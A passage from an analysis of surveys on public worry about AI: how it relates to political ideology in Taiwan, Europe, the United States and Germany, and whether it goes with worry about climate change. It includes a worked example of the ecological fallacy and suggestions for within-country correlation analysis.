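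The Democratic Progressive Party, the more liberal of Taiwan's two main parties, was in power at the time, and the government had high approval ratings. Supporters of different parties did not differ in how much risk they saw from AI, which is evidence against the idea that people worried less about AI because they trusted the government overseeing it.

Wen and Chen also cite a study by Araujo, Brosius and colleagues (2023) of automated decisions in the media, which found that right-wing Europeans were more concerned than others and more supportive of strict rules. Castelo and Ward found a similar pattern among American conservatives. Wen and Chen expected ideology to matter more as AI became more powerful, with conservatives feeling more threatened. In the United States, ideology did come to matter more for worry about extinction, but liberals, not conservatives, became more worried.

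All of the evidence that conservatives were warier, from Taiwan, Europe and the United States, dates from 2023 or earlier. The 2024 German survey found the left slightly more cautious. Opinion in several countries could have shifted as it did in the United States, but the surveys covered different topics in different places. Showing a shift in any of the other countries would require asking the same question there more than once.

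### Do countries that worry about climate change also worry about AI?

GlobeScan's 2023 survey covered 29,565 people in 31 countries and territories, including Sweden, Nigeria and Vietnam. Its figures of 64% for climate change and 26% for AI are for all the countries combined, so they don't show whether the countries most worried about one were also the most worried about the other.

Even separate figures for each country would be hard to interpret. With 31 countries, a correlation of 0.30 between worry about AI and worry about climate change would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.59. People in some countries may also choose the strongest answer more readily, whatever the question. That would make unrelated worries seem to go together across countries, just as people who rate everything high make them seem to go together among individuals.

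A strong correlation between countries would also say little about the people in them. Suppose that in half of the countries 70% call climate change very serious and 40% say the same about AI, while in the other half the figures are 50% and 20%. All the countries are the same size. The correlation between countries is a perfect 1. If the two answers are unrelated within every country, the correlation across all individuals is the covariance that the two 20-point gaps produce, divided by the two standard deviations:

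(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.49 × 0.46) = 0.04.

The relationship among individuals could even be negative. If the correlation within each country were −0.10, meaning that people who worried more about one issue worried slightly less about the other, the correlation across all individuals would be about −0.05. The correlation between countries would still be 1.

A better approach is to calculate the correlation between the two worries within each country. If all of GlobeScan's respondents rated both issues, each country's correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.06. Researchers could then compare the results with how sharply climate change divides the parties in each country. If politics connects the two worries, the correlation should be strongest where both issues divide the parties. If a general tendency to worry connects them, the correlation should be about as strong in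 countries where climate change is barely a party issue.
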